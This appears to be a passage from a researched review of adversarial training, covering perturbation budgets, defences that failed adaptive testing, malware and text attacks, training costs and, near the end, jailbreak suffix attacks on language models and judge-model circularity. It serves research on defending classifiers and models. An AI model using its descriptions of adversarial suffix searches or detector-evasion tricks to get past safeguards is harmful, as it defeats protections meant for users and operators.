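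The designer still has to specify how bad each mistake is, since the standard loss weights all examples equally. If missing a $10,000 fraud matters more than missing a $10 one, he has to give it more weight. But he is much better placed to know his own losses than the attacker's profits.

The defender also has to choose S, the set of changes the attacker may make, including their kind and size. The guarantee covers only changes in S. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could change pixel values by slightly more than the 0.3 used in training. Choosing a huge limit doesn't work either, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square, which no classifier could read.

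### The dispute over small changes

Vorobeychik holds that adversarial training needs no specific assumption about how attacks are generated. The training loop works with any program that turns an item into an attacked version of it, including a model of how people behave, such as the one Li and colleagues fitted to their Mechanical Turk data. In the same paper, he calls the usual cost functions "highly stylized". The two statements are compatible because the designer still has to choose a source of attacks, and any choice limits what the attacker can do.

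Most researchers measure those limits with a norm, a formula for the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance. According to Vorobeychik, work on security mostly used L1 and L2, while work on images uses L2 and L∞, more because of habits in the two fields than because of any analysis of attackers. Image researchers originally chose norms because setting a small enough limit was an easy way to get changes that people can't see. Norms are also the most common choice in malware detection, although researchers widely understand that a norm doesn't measure whether the altered program still works.

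Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized this practice much more sharply in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They counted more than fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random item from the data and may alter it within a fixed norm bound. They then looked for real attackers who would have to obey these rules.

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the match watchable, but his viewers don't mind if he crops the picture or adds a border.
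- A spammer can write a new message, or draw a new image, with no original to stay close to.
- A malware author needs a program that does its job and can rewrite everything else.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which the attacker's change had to be invisible. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. They pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The usual norms are also poor measures of visibility. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change under any of these norms.

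They tested the digit network of Mądry and colleagues against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. This attacker left the strokes and their immediate surroundings alone and changed the background freely. The network classified none of these images correctly. Even drawing random lines across the image worked, with a median of six tries to find an error. A larger budget would not have solved the problem, because one large enough to include these background changes would also have allowed the attacker to turn one digit into another.

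Their other objection is about an attacker who submits unaltered items until the model makes a mistake. On the CIFAR10 photographs, the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 4.8 per cent and the adversarially trained one 12.7 per cent, so this attacker would need about 21 tries on average against the first and only 8 against the second.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the rest about this, and the paper prints his view separately. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes on a standard test set than on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He therefore thought designers should weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect one. One defence broke even when an attacker was present 7.1 per cent of the time. Goodfellow also defended work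 on small changes as basic research that might later help with security.

Mądry and colleagues had claimed less for their budget than its later popularity suggests. They chose S to represent visual similarity, called better measures of similarity an important direction for research, and described robustness against well-defined attackers as a stepping stone. They fixed a set in advance because earlier defences had been built against particular attacks and offered no clear guarantee against others. That is a good reason to have some set S, but it doesn't show that the L∞ set is right for a spam filter, and on that question Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger case. They exempted from their criticism some older research on spam, which also limited the number of changed features but gave a realistic reason for the limit. Six years later, Fenaux and Kerschbaum wrote that the criticism "still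 partially holds up", though they also saw the field moving towards more realistic attacks.

### Training on one change and testing on another

The choice of S would matter less if training against small pixel changes also protected a model against other changes, but early results were discouraging. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved for a simple statistical model that robustness to one type of change must come at the expense of robustness to another. They also trained a digit-recognition network against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. It classified only 50 per cent of attacked images correctly, which they partly attributed to a flaw in the training that hides useful gradients from the attack.

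Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on photographs in 100 classes and tested them on attacks not used in training. These included image warping, as well as artificial fog and snow whose settings the attacker adjusted to mislead the network. Each score below gives a network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. The last column averages the scores over six unforeseen attacks.

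| L∞ training budget (out of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ attacks | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every hardened network was more accurate than the ordinary one on unforeseen attacks, so some protection carries over. But raising the L∞ training budget beyond about 8 lowered accuracy on everything except L∞ attacks. A researcher who tested only with L∞ attacks would have preferred a budget of 16 to one of 4, and lost accuracy on both unaltered images and unforeseen attacks. Training against L2 changes instead raised the score on unforeseen attacks to 50.7 at best, so the choice of norm mattered as well as the budget.

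Recent results are better, at least for some images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 1,440 combinations of network, training method and data set. All of them started from networks already trained on large image collections, most of them without adversarial training. The researchers trained these networks further with L∞ changes of up to 4 out of 255, then tested them with L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and snow. On two of the six data sets, the best network stayed above 80 per cent accuracy in every test. Networks that did well in one test also tended to do well in the others.

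No network reached that level on the other four data sets, and the best overall choice averaged about 66 per cent across all data sets and tests. The tests were also milder than those of 2019 in one respect, because the blur and snow were random. In the 2019 tests, Kang and colleagues let an attacker adjust the snow to fool the network, and found that light adjusted snow did more damage than heavy random snow.

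Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, still find that adversarial training protects poorly against unseen attacks, and they doubt that anyone can list all attacks in advance. They propose that the designer update the model whenever somebody discovers a new attack. The model must meet a strict limit on its losses against known attacks and a looser one during a grace period after each discovery. This resembles Facebook's approach to spam, except that the designer retrains on attacks he generates instead of on user reports.

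Simply training further on the new attack makes the model lose some of its resistance to the old ones. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's output scores. They therefore penalised such movements, both in the initial training and in the updates. In a sequence of attacks that included warping and recolouring, the penalty added 5.48 percentage points to the share of images that the model classified correctly under every attack. The designer has to know about an attack before training on it, so the first victims of a new one remain unprotected.

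A doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), replaces the norm with a model that generates the changes expected in the data. The model can describe changes such as different weather much better than a limit on each pixel can, but the designer then depends on the model's quality.

### What counts as a small change to a program

A norm gives the designer of an image classifier a rough idea of what people will notice. It is less useful for programs, because changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding a thousand bytes that never run may not change what it does.

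For malware, researchers have therefore replaced the distance with a list of conditions. *REPLICANT* (2026) uses four from earlier work: the attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the program must still do its malicious job, it must look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the changes must survive any clean-up the detector performs before analysis. On Android, the usual way to meet these conditions is to transplant working pieces of code from innocent apps into the malicious one. The size of an attack is then the number of transplants.

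A distance limit can include changes that aren't in the resulting set of attacks. According to *Phantomware* (2026), that set can even be empty, meaning that no working variant of a given program gets past a given detector. A designer who uses a distance limit might still train against thousands of altered feature lists for that program, losing accuracy on harmless files without stopping any real attack.

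Whether training on unrealistic attacks protects a model against realistic ones depends on the task. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on attacks that ignored the real constraints and tested them on attacks that respected them. This worked well for detecting traffic from hijacked computers. It helped only a little for text, and it didn't help at all for Windows malware, however many examples they used.

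They explain the difference by how far the attacks moved items and in which direction. In the traffic data, the unrealistic attacks moved items about as far as the realistic ones, and in much the same direction. In the malware data, the unrealistic attacks moved items in other directions and not nearly as far. This may also explain why Tong and colleagues had more success with simplified attacks on PDF detectors, especially after they stopped the simulated attacker from changing features that the malware needed. That restriction would have made the simulated changes more like those a real attacker could make.

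Training on working malware avoids the problem if the designer can get enough of it. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), adding correctly labelled evasive programs to the training data lowered the attack success rate on both data sets. But the researchers struggled to make the attack programs run reliably, and many of their samples fooled only the weaker detectors. A detector trained on these samples learns from the attacks that the attack programs can produce, which may not be the ones a skilled malware author would choose.

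A set S can also be too wide. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) start from games in which the attacker may change his data without limit. He can then defeat the classifier with data that have become nonsense and no longer serve his purpose, and a designer who prepares for him becomes too pessimistic. They therefore restrict the changes. Brückner and colleagues had the same difficulty with an attacker who deleted 25 words from every message.

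The designer may even be defending the wrong model. Gmail's malware scanner relies in part on a small neural network that identifies each file's type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers made that network misidentify files by changing just a few bytes, which compromised the later scanning. Small changes were a realistic threat here because they were all the attacker needed, but hardening only the malware classifier would have left the file-type network exposed. The researchers recommend starting from systems in use, looking for attacks that cause real harm, and judging defences by how much harder they make those attacks.

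### What counts as a small change to a text

For text, distance between word embeddings usually replaces distance in pixels. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, so "cash" is near "money" and far from "giraffe". This partly solves the problem that Li and Vorobeychik dealt with by grouping words. Vorobeychik points out that it still doesn't capture the meaning of whole sentences. For example, changing "buy now" to "buy never" replaces only one word but defeats the purpose of the advertisement.

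It isn't obvious which changes to a text are realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues treated an attack that swaps synonyms as realistic and one that misspells words as unrealistic. But the people in Ke and colleagues' experiment changed a letter or two far more often than they swapped synonyms. For a spam filter, misspellings may be better to train on, because a spammer only needs a message that his customers can still read. Swapping synonyms keeps the text natural, which matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

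With large language models, the attacker often wants an answer that the model has learned to refuse. In one kind of attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. The budget is then the length of this suffix. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that the training suffixes can be much shorter than the ones the model will face. Training on suffixes of a length proportional to √M is enough to withstand suffixes of a length proportional to M, so if attackers start using suffixes four times as long, the designer only needs to double the length in training. The proof covers a simplified type of model, but in experiments with real language models, attacks also succeeded more often when the square root of the attack length was larger relative to the training length.

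A designer who uses this result can therefore greatly underestimate the length of the attack and still be protected. Designers who relied on pixel budgets or the early cost estimates could not make such large errors safely. The result applies only to attacks that add a suffix, so it does not cover an attacker who rewords a request or spreads it over several messages, however short the text is.

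## Do simulated tests and computing cost also limit adversarial training?

Adversarial training isn't restricted to linear filters, as the early games were, because its attack needs only the gradient of the loss, which a computer can calculate for almost any neural network. The designer also doesn't have to meet the conditions that Brückner and colleagues needed for a single equilibrium.

In return, the designer gives up the exact solution, because the search may not reach the worst change. Mądry and colleagues justify training on such approximate attacks with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory. It implies that if the designer finds the worst change to each image and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, the worst-case loss also falls. The theorem assumes an exact worst change and a smooth loss, and neither condition held in their experiments. The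 loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training, which they offer as evidence that the method works anyway. This required large networks, because small ones trained against the strong attack ended up assigning every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

### When training weakens the attack

The training loop measures the loss only on the changes that its own attack finds. That loss can fall for two reasons:

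- No allowed change does much harm any more.
- Harmful changes still exist, but the attack no longer finds them.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that harmful changes to an image can still fool a network trained with a one-step attack. Such an attack relies on the loss rising in a straight line from the original image. Training can bend the loss so sharply around each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss a little further away, which weakens the attack and makes the network look robust.

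They measured this effect on networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. On an ordinary network, the one-step attack reached on average 19 per cent of the loss that a many-step attack reached, compared with 7 per cent on a network trained against the one-step attack. Changes calculated from the trained network made it misclassify 26.6 per cent of the test images, while changes calculated from a different, undefended network made it misclassify 36.3 per cent. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the lower figure mostly reflected a poor search for damaging changes.

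The designer also built the simulated spammer of 2004, but it always found the lowest-cost disguise the rules allowed. In adversarial training, the simulated attacker uses the network's gradients, so training can make it worse at attacking. If the designer then tests the finished network with the same attack, the result will be good but the designer will learn very little from it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and their co-authors proposed also training a network on images altered to mislead other, fixed networks, because the network in training can't weaken those attacks. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition, in which it faced other competitors' attacks. But their theorem about future attackers covers only those who lack access to the network and are not much stronger, on average, than the attackers used in training.

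### Defences that failed when others tested them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers chose defences whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no proof, and they kept to the attack budget in each paper. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, some by design and some by accident. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

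Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two exceptions. It kept 47 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR10 photographs, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. The other was a related method whose designers had claimed much less, about 16 per cent accuracy at half the budget.

One of the defeated defences combined adversarial training with a different way of encoding pixel values. Its designers reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack, but the re-test found only 30 per cent, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers' own results already included a sign that their search for attacks had failed, because attacks calculated on a separate network lowered accuracy further, to 67 per cent. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as a many-step attack doing less harm than a one-step attack, or random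 guessing finding errors that the search missed.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 recent ones from three major conferences and defeated them all, though not always completely. They had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and the designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked. (Those of the thirteenth didn't reply.)

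Adaptive testing has lowered some of the robustness figures reported for adversarially trained models. In one case, accuracy under attack fell from 50 to 32 per cent, although the same type of network reached over 40 per cent with adversarial training alone. Another defence used adversarially trained detectors. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to hold up because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", but the figure for one version fell from 55 to 37 per cent. The designers had tested it by maximizing a score that could rise without the attack getting closer to success.

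The basic method has withstood attacks much better than these additions to it. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks. A year after Athalye and colleagues' work, a separate team attacked the published photograph network and still measured about 45 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the original figure. None of the early spam filters went through comparable testing.

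### Adaptive tests, leaderboards and proofs

An adaptive test keeps the designer from deciding how the attacker searches. Athalye and colleagues recommend running it after the designer has fixed every detail of the defence, and starting again if he changes anything. Its value depends on the tester's skill. The test can disprove a claim of robustness by finding one successful attack, but it can't prove the claim, however many attacks fail. A designer who tests his own work has little reason to keep trying after many attacks have failed.

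Standard sets of attacks reduce this dependence on the tester. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every image classifier without manual tuning, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under it. A designer can no longer get a good score by choosing a weak attack or running a strong one badly, but can still tune the defence to those four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. A score on a standard set is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under attack, because a tester who studies the particular defence may find more errors.

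Neither kind of test shows whether the budget is realistic. Each leaderboard ranking uses one budget for all its entries, so a network can come first without resisting anything a real attacker would do. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, gives several reasons to run them. One is to protect a system that somebody will attack, which requires a realistic budget. Another is to measure how far machines still fall short of people, and an artificial budget can be enough for that.

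Certified defences come closest to removing the circularity, because they replace the simulated attacker with a proof that no change to a given image within the budget can alter the network's answer. But the designer still picks the budget. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, researchers have altered images beyond the certified limit in ways that people could not see, and the defence certified the wrong answer.

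Proofs also cover fewer images than tests suggest are safe. One early certified defence for ImageNet guaranteed correct answers on 12 per cent of images for changes with an L2 size of up to 3. Moving every pixel by 2 out of 255 produces a change of roughly that size, and adversarially trained networks have stayed correct on 43 per cent of images when attackers could move each pixel by that much. The comparison slightly favours the tests, because the L2 limit also allows larger changes to a few pixels. Fenaux and Kerschbaum write that provable defences also increase the computation needed for each classification by several orders of magnitude. The Bayesian spam filters had a similar problem.

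### What the extra steps cost

Ordinary training passes each batch of images forward and then backward through the network once to calculate how to adjust the weights. A k-step attack adds k more forward and backward passes before each adjustment, for a total of k + 1, so training against seven-step attacks should take about eight times as long.

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training took about seven times as long as ordinary training on the CIFAR10 photographs. They removed nearly all of the extra time by using each backward pass both to adjust the weights and to improve the attack. They trained on each batch several times in a row so that the attack could take several steps, and made proportionally fewer passes through the whole dataset.

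In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the one-step attack that earlier researchers had dismissed, but started it from a random point within the allowed range of changes. Each round of training then takes about as much computation as two ordinary rounds. They also applied general techniques for faster training, such as less precise arithmetic, to all three methods. Attacks on the networks in the table could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255.

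| Training method | Measured by | Correct, unaltered images | Correct, attacked images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shafahi and colleagues | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 minutes |
| Seven-step attack | Shafahi and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |
| Reused backward passes | Shafahi and colleagues | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 minutes |
| Seven-step attack, faster techniques | Wong and colleagues | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |
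| Reused backward passes, faster techniques | Wong and colleagues | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 minutes |
| One step from a random start, faster techniques | Wong and colleagues | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| The same with a longer step | Wong and colleagues | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |

The two teams used different networks and test attacks, so times and accuracies are comparable only within each team's rows. Wong and colleagues found that the one-step method took less than a fifth as long as the seven-step method, but its accuracy under attack was 4.6 percentage points lower.

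The last row shows the danger of saving time this way. When the step was only 60 per cent longer, the network had no resistance to a stronger attack. Yet it did better on unaltered images than the other three networks that Wong and colleagues trained with the faster techniques, so a designer who checked only unaltered images would have chosen it. Wong and colleagues called this sudden loss of resistance "catastrophic overfitting". They could stop training before it happened, but the network then classified only 70.9 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

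A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it fails at larger budgets, and that its main benefit is to make the changes smaller on average, which makes the one-step attack's straight-line assumption more accurate. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, still includes one-step training as a baseline for judging whether other methods avoid the collapse. To rule it out, a designer has to test with a stronger attack, but only occasionally, not at every training step.

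Computing time is therefore a weaker objection to adversarial training than it was to the Nash filters, which could take up to 150 times as long to train as ordinary ones. An adversarially trained network also classifies images as fast as any other network of its size. The savings in training helped most on large image collections. Earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors to train on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues needed four processors and about two days, and Wong and colleagues later cut the training time to 12 hours. The multiple of ordinary training time does not include the extra computing needed for the larger network that robustness usually requires.

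### The loss on ordinary images

Faster training doesn't remove the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, which is larger on harder tasks. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, seven-step training lowered this accuracy by about 8 percentage points on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it lowered accuracy from 78.8 to 59.9 per cent. The adversarially trained network still classified only 22.8 per cent of attacked CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with none for the ordinary network.

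These results allow the same break-even calculation that Samsinger and colleagues made. The hardened network does better overall only if attackers have altered more than about 45 per cent of the images when there are a hundred classes, or about 14 per cent when there are ten. Few operators of an image classifier would expect attackers to have altered nearly half of their images.

Accuracy under attack has improved since then. RobustBench has listed networks above 70 per cent on CIFAR10 at the budget of 8 since 2023. More than a quarter of the images are still open to an attacker, even though the collection is small and researchers have studied it for years.

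### Language models and deployed systems

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that even robustness to small, bounded changes is largely unsolved. They argue that researchers have since moved on to language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They base their argument on case studies and report no new experiments. Two of the four authors work at the AI developer Anthropic.

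An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label, and a number limits how much the attacker can change the image. Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually let the attacker write anything, so there is no set S to train against. In some studies, the attacker can also retrain the model.

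The inner search for attacks is also much less reliable. Small steps along a gradient work on pixels but not on words, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Developers therefore train mainly on attacks they already know. This teaches the model to refuse those requests but gives no measurable guarantee about new attacks. The original tests of some of these defences also overstated their robustness.

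Testing can also become circular again. People can't read every answer, so researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a designer protects a model with a filter that resembles this judge, the filter blocks whatever the judge would have counted as harmful. The defence can then score almost perfectly even though the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so testers have to measure usefulness as well. If the developer updates the model without announcing it, other researchers can't repeat the test.

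Computing cost matters more at this scale. Rando and colleagues put the cost of a single training run in the millions of dollars. If a run costs $5 million, using seven attack steps throughout would raise the cost to about $40 million. Developers can avoid most of the added cost by using attacks only during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that follows the main run.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum wrote in 2024 that proposals for making deployed models secure "remain mainly academic" and are difficult to implement. They wrote this in an introduction and did not survey companies, so it is weak evidence about how many companies use adversarial training. For language models, Rando and colleagues describe a mixture of safeguards, including training on known attacks, filtering inputs and outputs, and keeping details of the system secret. Developers also update their models as new attacks appear. This approach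 is closer to what Facebook did about spam than to the method of Mądry and colleagues.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies to their argument. One is that we should expect slower progress because researchers have finally taken up real security problems after years of artificial ones. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may generally be true, but they think resistance to the worst attack has barely improved, even if models fail less often on average. Fewer failures help an operator facing many casual attackers, but they help less against one determined attacker who can keep trying, because he needs only one request to work.
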